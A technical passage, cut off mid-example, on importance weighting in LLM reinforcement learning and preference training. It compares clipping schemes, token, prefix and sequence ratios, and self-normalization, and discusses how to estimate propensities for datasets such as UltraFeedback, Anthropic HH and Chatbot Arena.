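Clipping the weights at $c$ discards any probability the target policy gives a response beyond $c$ times the behavior policy's. With $c=2$, AA counts with probability 0.5 instead of the target policy's 0.81, and the estimate falls to 0.533. But clipping also keeps the average squared weight from exceeding $c$, however long the responses are.

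The size of the bias depends on how much of the target policy's probability falls on pairs whose weights exceed the cap. Under the normal approximation, truncating weights at 10 keeps about 40 percent of the total weight for pairs with $s^2=8$, but only 0.002 percent for pairs with $s^2=80$, where the estimate would be close to zero whatever people preferred. Dividing by the average weight corrects the scale (in the example, it raises the estimate from 0.533 to 0.772), but AA remains underrepresented.

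PPO clips its objective instead of just the weight. For a token with ratio $r_t$ and advantage $A_t$, it maximizes

$$\min\big(r_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

often with $\epsilon=0.2$. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, write the gradient as a product:

$$\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}\cdot A_t\cdot r_t\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

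The factor $r_t$ is the importance correction. The factor $\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}$ is 0 when the advantage is positive and $r_t$ already exceeds $1+\epsilon$, or when the advantage is negative and $r_t$ is already below $1-\epsilon$. Otherwise it is 1. This factor stops an example from pushing the policy further in a direction it has already moved, but it does not correct for the distribution the examples were sampled from.

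Clipping doesn't set a hard limit on how far the policy can move either. It removes the incentive to go further but doesn't pull the policy back. In *EPIC*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample with one good and one bad action, which the behavior policy takes equally often. Once both ratios have left the clipping range, the objective stays flat even as the bad action's probability goes to zero and the KL divergence goes to infinity. When that probability is 0.001, the divergence is about 2.8 nats.

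### Separate limits for good and bad responses

TOPR, a method from Le Roux and colleagues, gives responses with a positive reward a weight of 1 and truncates the importance weight of responses with a negative reward to $\min(w,1)$.

Because $w\ge 1+\log w$, raising the log-probability of positively rewarded responses without any weight maximizes a lower bound on the true objective. Dropping the weight fails for negative rewards, because training could improve the objective forever by lowering the probability of a bad response. With the weight $\min(w,1)$, a bad response loses its influence as the policy stops producing it. Le Roux and colleagues prove that any positive floor on the weights for negative rewards makes the objective unbounded.

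The experiment used Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The starting model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 problems, and training made one pass over this fixed dataset. With unweighted REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, the model improved at first, but then its output became mostly unusable. Untruncated importance weights did as well as TOPR under the default settings.

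The success of ordinary importance weighting depended on the training code capping the gradient norm at 1 and on only about a third of the solutions being wrong. Even then, the gradients grew steadily as the policy moved away from the data. With a cap of 100 and 60 percent wrong solutions, ordinary importance weighting made the model worse: 31 percent of its chains of reasoning were bad after training, compared with 12 percent for the starting model. TOPR still improved on the starting model under these conditions. Truncating the weights of both good and bad solutions reached a slightly higher peak than TOPR, but it couldn't recover when correct solutions were scarce.

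Training collapsed without the weights, but much of their benefit came from stopping the updates that make bad responses less likely, which a weight can do without being an accurate density ratio.

### The geometric mean

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) weights a response by the geometric mean of its token ratios, $w^{1/T}$ for $T$ tokens. This flattens the weight, as OCRM does, with an exponent that depends on length.

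If all responses have the same length, dividing by the average weight gives the average of $f$ under a policy proportional to $\mu^{1-1/T}\,\pi^{1/T}$. In the two-token example, that policy picks A 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the behavior policy and 90 percent for the target policy. Its total preference is 0.688. With 100 tokens, it would pick A only 50.5 percent of the time, so the geometric mean barely corrects the distribution for long responses. When lengths vary, it also corrects long responses less than short ones.

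GSPO's clipping ranges are correspondingly narrow. In the experiments of Li, Wu and colleagues, the range was 0.9997 to 1.0004, so every response inside it had a weight within 0.04 percent of 1. This range allows a sequence-level ratio between 0.74 and 1.49 for a response of 1,000 tokens, and between 0.07 and 37 for one of 9,000 tokens. In practice, GSPO filters responses by their average change in log-probability per token and barely reweights them.

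Developers haven't settled on whether to clip individual tokens or whole sequences. Li, Wu and colleagues list Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld among recent models trained with GSPO, which clips whole sequences, while DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 still clip token by token.

### Token-level ratios

PPO and GRPO weight each token's update by that token's ratio alone. They don't multiply ratios across the sequence, so the variance doesn't grow with length. But the weight corrects only the choice of the current token, and the tokens before and after it still come from the behavior policy.

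In the example, weighting by the first token's ratio gives 0.66, which is the win rate if the target policy chose the first word and the behavior policy the second. Weighting by the second token's ratio gives 0.62. The gains over 0.5 are 0.16 and 0.12, or 0.28 together, while the true gain is 0.312. The missing 0.032 comes from the interaction between the words: A is worth more after another A, and the target policy writes AA far more often. The algebra is

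$$\prod_t r_t = 1+\sum_t (r_t-1)+\text{products of two or more such differences}.$$

Token-level weighting keeps the sum and drops the products. This approximation is accurate when all the ratios are near 1 and the response is short enough that the products stay small.

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) bounds the resulting error in the gradient. If $D$ is the sum of $|\log r_t|$ over the response, the gap between the token-level and sequence-level gradients is at most proportional to $e^D-1$. A hundred tokens with log ratios of $\pm 0.05$ give $D=5$ and a factor of about 147. This is a worst case, because positive and negative log ratios can cancel in the product of the ratios but not in $D$.

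### Prefix ratios

A prefix ratio, also called a cumulative ratio, multiplies the token ratios up to the current token and stops there:

$$r_{1:t}=\prod_{k=1}^{t} r_k.$$

Given the first $t$ tokens, the product of the later ratios averages 1. Including the later ratios when estimating a quantity that depends only on those $t$ tokens therefore adds variance without correcting any bias.

Li, Wu and colleagues derive an exact identity from this. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy, and let $A^\mu_t$ be the amount by which token $t$ changes the expected reward when the behavior policy writes the rest. Then

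$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\sum_t r_{1:t}\,A^\mu_t\right].$$

In the example, an A in the first position raises the expected win rate from 0.5 to 0.7, and a second A raises it to 0.9. The first position contributes 0.16 on average over all four responses, and the second contributes 0.152. These sum to 0.312, which equals the true gain.

Using the prefix ratio instead of the sequence-level ratio reduces variance most for early tokens. Zhang, Ye and colleagues show that when the two policies are close, the prefix ratio at token $t$ has about $t/T$ times the variance of the sequence-level ratio, where $T$ is the response length. In a 1,000-token response, this reduces the variance by a factor of about 100 at the tenth token but not at all at the last token, where the prefix is the whole response.

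Preference data rarely allow this saving. A person judges a finished response, so the vote doesn't measure the value of its first ten tokens. Giving every token the same score produces the wrong average for all but the last. In the example, the first token's prefix ratio still gives 0.66, because the behavior policy wrote the second word. CTPO (the training method of Zhang, Ye and colleagues) and EPIC both assign scores this way. The proofs of unbiasedness require an advantage that depends only on the prefix, so they don't cover the objectives used in training. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on two complete responses, so it needs the sequence-level ratio of each.

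### Self-normalization

Self-normalization divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of examples:

$$\hat I_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i f_i}{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

As the sample grows, the average weight approaches 1, so the self-normalized estimator converges to the same value as ordinary importance weighting. It often varies less because an excess of high-weight responses raises both the numerator and the denominator. If a sample of four responses contains AA twice and AB and BA once each, the ordinary estimate is 1.54, which is impossible because a win rate can't exceed 1, while the self-normalized estimate is 0.855. With 100 responses, self-normalization reduces the standard error in the example from 0.122 to 0.017. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, calls self-normalization a multiplicative baseline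 correction, in contrast to the additive correction in doubly robust estimators.

Any constant factor in the weights also cancels, so a developer needs the propensities only up to a common multiple.

The cost is a bias in small samples, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of two averages. With a single response, the weight cancels completely and the estimate is just $f_1$. Its expected value is therefore the unweighted average:

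| Responses per estimate | Expected estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.613 |
| 4 | 0.707 |
| 100 | about 0.810 |
| Unlimited | 0.812 |

The bias is roughly proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of responses that share a denominator, so it can be large in mini-batch training, which computes each update from a few examples. With batches of four, the average over a million batches is still 0.707. About 32 percent of the batches contain no AA, and normalization then gives full weight to responses that the target policy rarely produces. Dividing by the average weight over the whole dataset would avoid most of this bias, but the developer would have to recompute that average as the policy changes.

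Normalizing within each prompt is even riskier because many preference datasets contain only one pair per prompt. Every pair in such a dataset would get a weight of 1, and the correction would disappear. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normalizes clipped sequence-level ratios within small groups of responses to one prompt, counting only correct responses. If a group has exactly one correct response, that response gets a weight of 1 whatever its ratio. If a group has none, the denominator is zero and the method sets all the weights to zero.

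Self-normalization can't help when one weight dominates, because dividing every weight by the same number leaves their proportions, and therefore the effective sample size, unchanged. If one response has 99 percent of the total weight, the estimate is about 1 if that response won its comparison and about 0 if it lost.

Self-normalization also does not make up for responses missing from the sample. In the earlier sample, importance weighting turned a constant win rate of 70 percent into 11 percent, and self-normalization would return exactly 70. But if the win rate changed with the number of A's, the estimate would still contain no information about the responses that the target policy typically writes.

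### Which ratio trains best

Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) compared several importance ratios on deliberately old samples in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on math problems with automatic answer checking and delayed each batch so that the policy being trained was 64 to 79 updates ahead of the one that generated the responses. Their method, MinPRO, multiplies the current token's ratio by the smallest ratio among earlier tokens in the response. The scores are average percentages over seven math benchmarks.

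| Weight on each token's update | Score |
|---|---|
| Token ratio, PPO-style clipping (GRPO) | 47.0 |
| Geometric mean over the response, PPO-style clipping (GSPO) | 48.2 |
| Self-normalized weights (SNIB) | 49.1 |
| Prefix ratio, capped at 5 | 52.7 |
| Token ratio, capped at 5 (CISPO) | 56.6 |
| Geometric mean of the prefix, capped at 5 | 57.3 |
| MinPRO, capped at 5 | 58.3 |

Among the four methods with a cap of 5, the prefix ratio did worst, even though it is the one recommended on theoretical grounds. MinPRO did best, though its weight isn't an importance weight for any obvious distribution. The treatment of large ratios mattered more than the choice of ratio. GRPO and CISPO use the same token ratios, but GRPO discards the gradient of a token whose ratio has moved too far, while CISPO keeps it and caps the weight, and their scores differ by 9.6 points. When the lag was at most 15 updates,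 GRPO, GSPO, CISPO and MinPRO all scored between 57.8 and 59.3.

Lei and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its scores on these same benchmarks, which hides any later collapse. SNIB's low score doesn't isolate the effect of self-normalization, because SNIB is a complete method that differs in other ways too.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues report better results for the prefix ratio, using newer samples. On four competition benchmarks, with models that could run Python code, CTPO averaged 51.4 percent for Qwen3-4B, compared with 47.7 for GSPO and 43.2 for GRPO. For Qwen3-14B, the averages were 58.8, 55.5 and 54.6. CTPO also widens its clipping range in proportion to $\sqrt t$ to match the growing spread of the prefix ratio. With a fixed range, the 14B model averaged 55.7, so nearly all of its gain over GSPO depended on the clipping rule.

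The EPIC experiments support the same conclusion. Li, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with eight updates per batch and averaged three runs of each method over four math benchmarks. EPIC scored 39.3 percent, DAPO 35.5, CTPO 34.0, GSPO 32.8 and GRPO 28.7. The exact identity motivates EPIC, but its training weight is the geometric mean of the prefix ratio, $r_{1:t}^{1/t}$. DAPO, a variant of GRPO with token-level ratios and a higher upper clipping bound, outscored CTPO, which uses the exact prefix ratio. In a separate comparison, raising GRPO's upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 improved its score by over 5 points, to 34.0.

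An ablation of EPIC tests the weight and the clipping bounds separately. On the final AIME 2024 evaluation, the full method scored about 33.3 percent. Using the prefix ratio as the weight lowered this to 31.3. Keeping the geometric mean but calculating the bounds from the raw probability of the prefix lowered it to 27.1, because clipping then affected almost only the beginning of each response. This drop was about three times as large as the drop from changing the weight.

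### Training without the correction

Zhang, Kim and colleagues tested separately the effects of the factor $r_t$ and the gate in PPO's gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, and made two updates per batch for 300 steps. When they removed the correction by setting $r_t$ to 1 and kept the gate, training remained stable and progressed only marginally more slowly. Training became unstable when they removed the gate and kept $r_t$. Removing the correction from DAPO and GSPO didn't destabilize them either.

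The run without either factor was also unstable, even though it contained no ratios. This doesn't fit the explanation that clipping works by removing large ratios, which add variance to the gradient.

Distribution mismatch can't be the whole explanation either. With one update per batch, the behavior and target policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping never takes effect. Even in this setting, GRPO's reward rose and then collapsed within 800 steps as the policy drifted far from its starting point. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) didn't prevent the collapse.

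Zhang, Kim and colleagues then replaced the ratio-based gate with one that needs no behavior policy. Their method, LGPO, ignores a response if the geometric mean of its token probabilities under the current policy exceeds about 0.86. They argue that responses with such high token probabilities cause unusually large changes in the distribution for a given change in probability. LGPO was stable with one update per batch. With 16, its final reward was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for GRPO. Training collapsed within 100 steps when the same share of responses was discarded at random, so it matters which updates are blocked, as well as how many.

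These results suggest that clipping helps mainly by limiting how the policy moves, but the need for a limit depends on the rest of the algorithm. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation and so takes smaller steps, finished at 0.74 normally, 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without clipping. The evidence comes only from models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, tasks with checkable answers, and at most 16 updates per batch. Zhang, Kim and colleagues expect the correction to matter more as samples get older.

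### Recent samples and distant datasets

Most of these reinforcement-learning experiments reuse samples from the same model a few updates earlier. Even the largest lag that Lei and colleagues tested, 256 to 271 updates, is between two versions of one model. In the EPIC run, the average absolute log prefix ratio was typically about 0.7, even though responses ran to roughly 9,000 tokens. When another model wrote the preference pairs, the absolute log ratio between the target policy and that model can exceed 0.7 within a few words.

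In these training loops, $\mu$ is a recent version of the policy, so the ratio $\pi/\mu$ measures both the mismatch with the data and the policy's recent movement. When another model wrote the responses in a preference dataset, the ratio can be far from 1 before the policy has moved at all. Many token ratios would be outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 before the first update, and a PPO-style gate would block updates just because Olmo differs from Qwen. Limiting movement requires comparing the policy with its own starting point, while correcting the distribution requires propensities from the model that wrote the responses. The same distinction applies to DRPO, the doubly robust training method of Xu and colleagues, which also clips its ratios.

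Leaving out the correction also does less harm in reinforcement learning, because the next batch comes from a newer policy and an error in one update doesn't persist in the data. A preference dataset stays fixed, so its imbalance affects every pass. The math experiments also use answer checkers, which score any response by the same rule, whereas a misspecified reward model's errors depend on the mix of training pairs. The finding that GRPO can do without its correction is therefore weak evidence about whether a reward model trained on another model's responses can.

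## Estimating propensities when the source models were not recorded

Most preference datasets don't record the propensities that importance weights require. To recover them later, a developer needs the source model's name and exact version, the system prompt (instructions that precede the user's prompt), the sampling settings, and any rule used to select some responses over others.

Reinforcement learning systems can record which model wrote each response because they generate their own data. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs several versions of a policy at once. It tags each prompt with a version, generates the whole response with that version, and later uses that version's probabilities as the denominator of the importance weights. Preference datasets rarely include such a record.

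### What three datasets record

UltraFeedback, which Zhou and colleagues used to test WPO, has the most varied sources. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it from 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 that included three commercial models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Bard). To vary the answers further, they added a randomly chosen principle, such as an instruction to be honest, to the system prompt for each response. GPT-4 then scored the four responses together.

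Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" (HH) data come from models that changed during the project. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes three groups of helpfulness comparisons:

- About 44,000 use responses from one base model.
- About 52,000 use rejection sampling, in which a preference model picks the best of several candidates, usually 16.
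- About 22,000 use models that Anthropic updated roughly weekly for five weeks, often running several at once.

The two responses in a comparison could come from the same model or from different ones. Anthropic also dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. According to Anthropic's description, each line in the public files contains only a chosen and a rejected text. A reader can tell which group a helpfulness comparison belongs to, but not which model wrote each response.

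| | UltraFeedback | Anthropic HH | Chatbot Arena, 2023 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of a response | Model name | Group only | Model name |
| Choice of models | Four of 17, at random | Changed over time | Uneven probabilities, not in the release |
| Selection of responses | None before scoring | Best of several, for one group | None |
| Token probabilities | No | No | No |

The operators of Chatbot Arena, by contrast, know one propensity exactly, the probability of drawing each pair of models. The site draws two anonymous models for each visitor and favors pairs whose ranking is still uncertain (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). If it draws pair $a$ with probability $P_t(a)$ at time $t$, each vote on that pair gets a weight of $1/P_t(a)$, so a vote on a pair drawn 5 percent of the time counts 20 times. The weighted average of the votes is then an unbiased estimate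 of each model's win rate against each other model. Chiang and colleagues weight the Bradley–Terry fit in the same way, so that the ranking doesn't depend on which pairs the site favored.

The method needs every pair to have a reasonable chance of appearing. In a simulation with four models, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) guarantees this by drawing one of the six possible pairs uniformly at random 10 percent of the time. Each pair's probability is therefore at least 1 in 60, so no weight exceeds 60. A designer can set such a limit in advance for six pairs of models, but not for all possible texts.

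Arena's weights don't need the probability of any text. They change how often each pair of models appears and leave the models themselves alone, so the probabilities of the responses cancel:

$$\frac{P'(a)\,\mu_{1}(y\mid x)\,\mu_{2}(y'\mid x)}{P_t(a)\,\mu_{1}(y\mid x)\,\mu_{2}(y'\mid x)}=\frac{P'(a)}{P_t(a)}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two models in the pair and $P'(a)$ is the desired frequency. For a target policy outside the pool, nothing cancels, so the text probabilities are needed.

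LMSYS (2023), the group that started the site, released 33,000 conversations without even $P_t(a)$. The fields include the model names, the text, the vote and the time. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) applies inverse-probability weights to Arena votes. An outsider can estimate these weights by counting how often each pair of models appears. The counts should cover short periods, because the sampling rule changes as votes arrive.

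### Fitting one model to the pooled responses

The simplest substitute for an unknown behavior policy is a model trained to imitate it. Xu and colleagues use the true behavior policy when they have it and a suitable existing model when they don't. Failing both, they fine-tune a model on the responses in the dataset:

$$\hat\mu=\arg\max_{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log m(y_i\mid x_i)+\log m(y'_i\mid x_i)\big].$$

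This requires only the texts, and it uses rejected responses as well as chosen ones. With enough data and a flexible enough model, $\hat\mu$ approaches the average policy behind the dataset, whatever mixture of models, system prompts and settings produced the responses.

This approach needs a very accurate $\hat\mu$. Suppose $\hat\mu$ puts the log-probability of each token 0.01 nats too low on average. Its perplexity, the usual measure of fit, is then only 1 percent worse than the best possible. Over a 300-token response, however, the error adds up to 3 nats, so the estimated propensity is too small by a factor of $e^3$ and the weight is about 20 times too large. For a pair of such responses, the weight is about 400 times too large.

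Self-normalization would remove the common factor if all responses had the same length and the same error. But the same per-token bias multiplies the weight of a 100-token response by 2.7 and that of a 500-token response by 148. A slightly imperfect fit therefore inflates the longer response's weight 55 times as much as the shorter one's.

On responses the model hasn't trained on, its log-probabilities are always too low on average, because no model can assign higher average log-probabilities than the policy that generated the text. On its training examples, they can be too high, because fine-tuning raises the probability of those exact responses. This makes the examples' weights too small. Xu and colleagues mention the standard remedy, which is to fit the model on one part of the data and compute weights on another.

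Their accuracy theorem uses the relative error in a whole response's propensity. To keep that error to 10 percent over 300 tokens, the average bias must stay below about 0.0003 nats per token. No developer could confirm from the training loss that the bias is this small, because the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

In their summarization experiments, Xu and colleagues use an existing model fine-tuned on a filtered subset of the data, which they count as misspecified. For the HH data, they had to train a model because the original is unavailable. To give accurate propensities there, a single model has to represent all of the base model, the best-of-16 selection and the weekly updates.

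### Rescoring with the original models

When the dataset names its sources and their weights are public, a developer can run each response back through them. If source $k$ wrote a share $p_k$ of the responses, the behavior policy is the mixture

$$\mu_{\text{mix}}(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\mu_k(y\mid x).$$

Each $\mu_k$ must include the system prompt and sampling settings of the original run. For UltraFeedback, this means restoring the principle that accompanied the response, or averaging over all the principles that might have accompanied it.

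UltraFeedback's three commercial models are closed, so their terms in the sum cannot be computed. About a third of randomly formed pairs contain at least one response from these models. Dropping those pairs does not bias the propensities, because models were assigned to prompts at random and the remaining data follow the mixture of the other 14, but it removes most of the best answers. Scoring the remaining 211,000 or so responses under all 14 open models takes about 3 million evaluations, a large but feasible computation.

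Different models also split text into different tokens, so the ratio of two models' probabilities for a single token often doesn't exist, although the ratio for the whole text does. Most of the token-level stabilizers from reinforcement learning are therefore ruled out, because they assume that both policies share a vocabulary.

Rescoring fails when a detail differs from the original run. A later release of the same model, a missing blank line in the prompt format or a different temperature changes every token's probability slightly. These changes can add up to a large error over a full response, as in the earlier example with 0.01 nats per token.

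### Mixture weights or source-specific weights

If a dataset names the source of each response, a developer can divide by that source's probability alone rather than the probability under the mixture of all $K$ sources. This takes one evaluation per response instead of $K$. Both methods give unbiased averages when every source can produce everything the target policy writes, but they behave very differently in finite samples.

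Suppose a target policy is identical to one of 17 sources, each with an equal share of the data, and the other 16 write recognizably different text. Source-specific weights give the target's own responses a weight of 1 and all the others almost 0. The average weight in any realistic sample is then about 1/17, so the estimate is far too low. With mixture weights, the target's own responses get a weight of 17 and the average is 1, as it should be. Source-specific weighting relies on the other 16 models eventually producing the target's text, which may never happen.

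The mixture also limits the weights. If the target policy generated a share $p$ of the data, then $\mu_{\text{mix}}\ge p\,\pi$ and no weight can exceed $1/p$. Making fresh responses from the current policy 10 percent of the data would cap the weights at 10, however long the responses are. The cap loosens as training moves the policy away from the version that generated those responses.

Research on bandits, where a system takes one action and sees one reward, has compared these choices in detail. Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, start from an earlier finding that mixture weights sometimes lose to a third option. This option computes a separate source-specific estimate for each source and counts the noisier ones less. Huh and Seo derive the unbiased weights with the lowest variance in a class that contains all of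 these. With $n$ examples and reward $f$, their estimator is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\mu_{\text{mix}}(y_i)}f_i+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\left(1-\frac{\mu_k(y_i)}{\mu_{\text{mix}}(y_i)}\right)\right].$$

The second part has mean zero, so it introduces no bias. The coefficients $\alpha_k$ that make it cancel as much noise as possible are the solution to $K$ linear equations whose entries can be computed from the data.

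Huh and Seo tested the estimator on four classification datasets. An action is a guess at the label, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess. The target policy always follows a trained classifier. One source follows the classifier 95 percent of the time and otherwise guesses at random, while the other follows it 5 percent of the time. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the second source supplied ten times as much data as the first.

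| Weights | Letter | OptDigits |
|---|---|---|
| Source-specific | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Source-specific, noisier sources counted less | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Mixture | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Optimal | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Across all settings tested, the optimal weights had lower error than these alternatives in all 276 comparisons with known propensities and in 262 of 276 with estimated propensities.

The advantage would probably disappear for long responses, because it depends on several sources taking the same actions with different probabilities. If each text is plausible under only one source, $\mu_k/\mu_{\text{mix}}$ equals $1/p_k$ for that source's own responses and 0 for responses from other sources. The correction then sums to exactly zero over the dataset, and the optimal weights reduce to mixture weights. The mixture is therefore the sensible default for preference data from many models.

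### Training a classifier to estimate the ratio

A classifier can estimate the ratio without estimating either probability. The developer samples $n_\pi$ responses from the target policy, takes $n_\mu$ responses to the same prompts from the dataset, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If $D(x,y)$ is its probability that a response came from the target policy,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\frac{n_\mu}{n_\pi}\cdot\frac{D(x,y)}{1-D(x,y)}.$$

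In the earlier example with responses A and B, A would appear 800 times in 1,000 responses from the dataset and 300 times in 1,000 responses from the target policy. An ideal classifier therefore gives A a probability of 300/1,100 of coming from the target policy. The corresponding odds are 300/800 = 0.375, which is the correct weight.

The classifier requires fresh responses from the target policy, but no votes on them and no information about the sources. It can therefore be used when the source responses came from closed models, forgotten system prompts or best-of-16 selection. Its error doesn't necessarily grow with response length, as the error of a product of token probabilities does.

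The classifier method breaks down when the two sets are easy to separate, which is when a correction matters most. If the classifier perfectly separates 10,000 responses from each set, the developer learns only that the ratios are extreme. Whether a dataset response gets a weight of $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-15}$ then depends on how long the classifier trained and how strongly the developer regularized it. Superficial differences can cause the same failure. If the dataset's texts lost their final line break during cleaning, the classifier can use that alone to separate the sets and give every dataset response a weight near zero. The developer also has to retrain the classifier as the policy changes.

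### When the two responses are not independent draws

The pair weight that Ackermann and colleagues derive multiplies two separate ratios, and the theory of Xu and colleagues also assumes two independent responses from one policy. In general, the denominator is the *joint propensity* $\nu(y,y'\mid x)$, the probability that the whole collection procedure puts these two responses together:

$$w=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x)}{\nu(y,y'\mid x)}.$$

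The joint propensity equals $\mu(y\mid x)\,\mu(y'\mid x)$ only when the two responses are drawn independently from the same policy. UltraFeedback doesn't meet this condition even before any selection, because four different models answer each prompt and the two responses in a pair always come from different models.

Top-p sampling leaves two draws independent but changes the probability of each. At every step, it keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold $p$, discards the rest, and rescales. If the kept tokens typically hold 99 percent of the probability, the true propensity of a 300-token response is $0.99^{-300}\approx 20$ times its probability under the unmodified model. A response with even one discarded token has a propensity of zero, although the softmax alone would give it a positive probability.

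Such settings can vary within one project. Anthropic's researchers removed top-p sampling from some model comparisons after finding that people preferred responses without it. Those comparisons are part of the HH training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists temperature, top-p, maximum length and the number of candidates among the choices in rejection sampling, and notes that the details are poorly documented in the literature.

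Best-of-$n$ selection distorts the propensities much more. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that another draw from $\mu$ gets a lower score than $y$. If ties are rare, the selected response has probability

$$\mu_n(y\mid x)\approx n\,\mu(y\mid x)\,F(y)^{n-1}.$$

With $n=16$, the highest-scoring response is 16 times more likely than under the base model, and a median response is about 2,000 times less likely. Computing the correction requires both the scoring model and the base model. The propensity of a pair is still the product of the two responses' propensities if they come from separate batches of 16, but not if they are the best two of one batch, because then each response's selection depends on the other.

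Pairing rules create a stronger dependence. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe for UltraFeedback that pairs the best of four responses with a random one of the other three. Another rule, MaxMin, pairs the best response with the worst, and the paper applies it to a pool of 30 models.

The table shows how often each rule would produce certain pairs, compared with two independent draws, if all the candidates came independently from one policy. Each response is described by its quality percentile under that policy.

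| Quality percentiles | Best of four with a random other | Best and worst of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 40 | 0.5 | $4\times10^{-26}$ |
| 95 and 90 | 1.8 | $2\times10^{-34}$ |
| 95 and 5 | 1.8 | 23 |

Under MaxMin, responses at the 95th and 90th percentiles can each be fairly common in the dataset but are almost never paired with each other. A product of two separate propensities cannot represent this. A pooled model would treat such a pair as well covered.

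Some rules choose pairs with a reward model that keeps learning during data collection. *ActiveUltraFeedback* introduces two such rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS. DeltaUCB always takes the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality, so every other pair of the same candidates has no chance of selection. DRTS draws two random guesses at the rewards from the model's uncertainty and takes the best response under one guess and the worst under the other. A developer who saved the candidates and the reward model at each step could rerun the DRTS draws to estimate the selection probability.

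These rules are popular because they can reduce the number of annotations needed. Melikidze and colleagues used them to match or beat the results of standard datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotations. The resulting data, though efficient for training, can be nearly useless for reweighting.

UltraFeedback contains scores for all four responses to each prompt, so a developer can remove the selection step by forming new pairs at random instead of using the usual ones. The labels are still not quite independent of the other candidates, because GPT-4 saw all four responses when it scored them. When only the selected pairs are available, a classifier can estimate the joint ratio directly if it is trained to distinguish dataset pairs from pairs of fresh responses from the target policy.

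Anthropic's removal of weak preferences makes close pairs rarer, which a joint propensity could in principle correct. But it also changes which votes are recorded, because a pair on which most people are nearly indifferent enters the data only when someone feels strongly. The label probability then no longer cancels, so weights cannot fix this second problem.

### Checks on estimated propensities

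The average weight should be 1, so checking it can reveal bad propensities. In the 300-token example, a consistent bias of 0.01 nats per token would give an average of about 20 for single responses. An average far below 1 is harder to interpret, because long responses can cause it even when the propensities are exact.

The weights can also average exactly 1 when they correct nothing. If the estimated behavior policy equals the target policy, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size equals the actual one. In the example with responses A and B, the estimate then stays at 1.8 when the true value is 3.8. A developer can easily make this mistake by writing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the denominator and starting training from a copy of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The diagnostics are then perfect at the first step, even if another company's model wrote all the data.

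A better test uses features whose average under the target policy is easy to measure. For any feature $h$, such as length, the presence of a list or a refusal, correct weights satisfy

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,h(x_i,y_i)\approx\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[h(x,y)\big].$$

The developer computes the right side by sampling from the target policy, without any votes. In the failed example, the weighted share of A is 80 percent, but its share in fresh samples is 30 percent. A length check would also expose a fitted model's bias toward long responses. But weights that pass the test for length and formatting may still be wrong for accuracy or tone, and extreme weights make every such comparison noisy.

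For a mixture of known sources, the average of $\mu_k/\mu_{\text{mix}}$ should also be 1 for each source. This check has little noise because the ratio can't exceed $1/p_k$, but it detects almost no errors in the probabilities when texts are long. If a source's own responses are $e^{50}$ times more likely under it than under any other, an error of a factor of $e^3$ in its probabilities leaves the ratio almost unchanged.

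The most informative check is to generate a dataset with open models, using the same prompts, settings and selection procedure as the real dataset, and then estimate the propensities as if the sources were unknown. Comparing the estimates with the true propensities gives the error for each response. The result applies to the real dataset only to the extent that its prompts, settings and selection procedure are known, and for the HH data they are not known very well.

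### Can estimated propensities beat the true ones?

Statisticians have found that estimated propensities can give more accurate averages than the true ones, and similar results exist for bandits and reinforcement learning. The example with A and B shows why. With three Bs in a sample of ten, one more than expected, the true weights gave an estimate of 5.5. Now estimate the propensities from the sample itself, as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The weights become $0.3/0.7$ and $0.7/0.3$, and the estimate is

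$$0.7\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times1+0.3\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times5=3.8,$$

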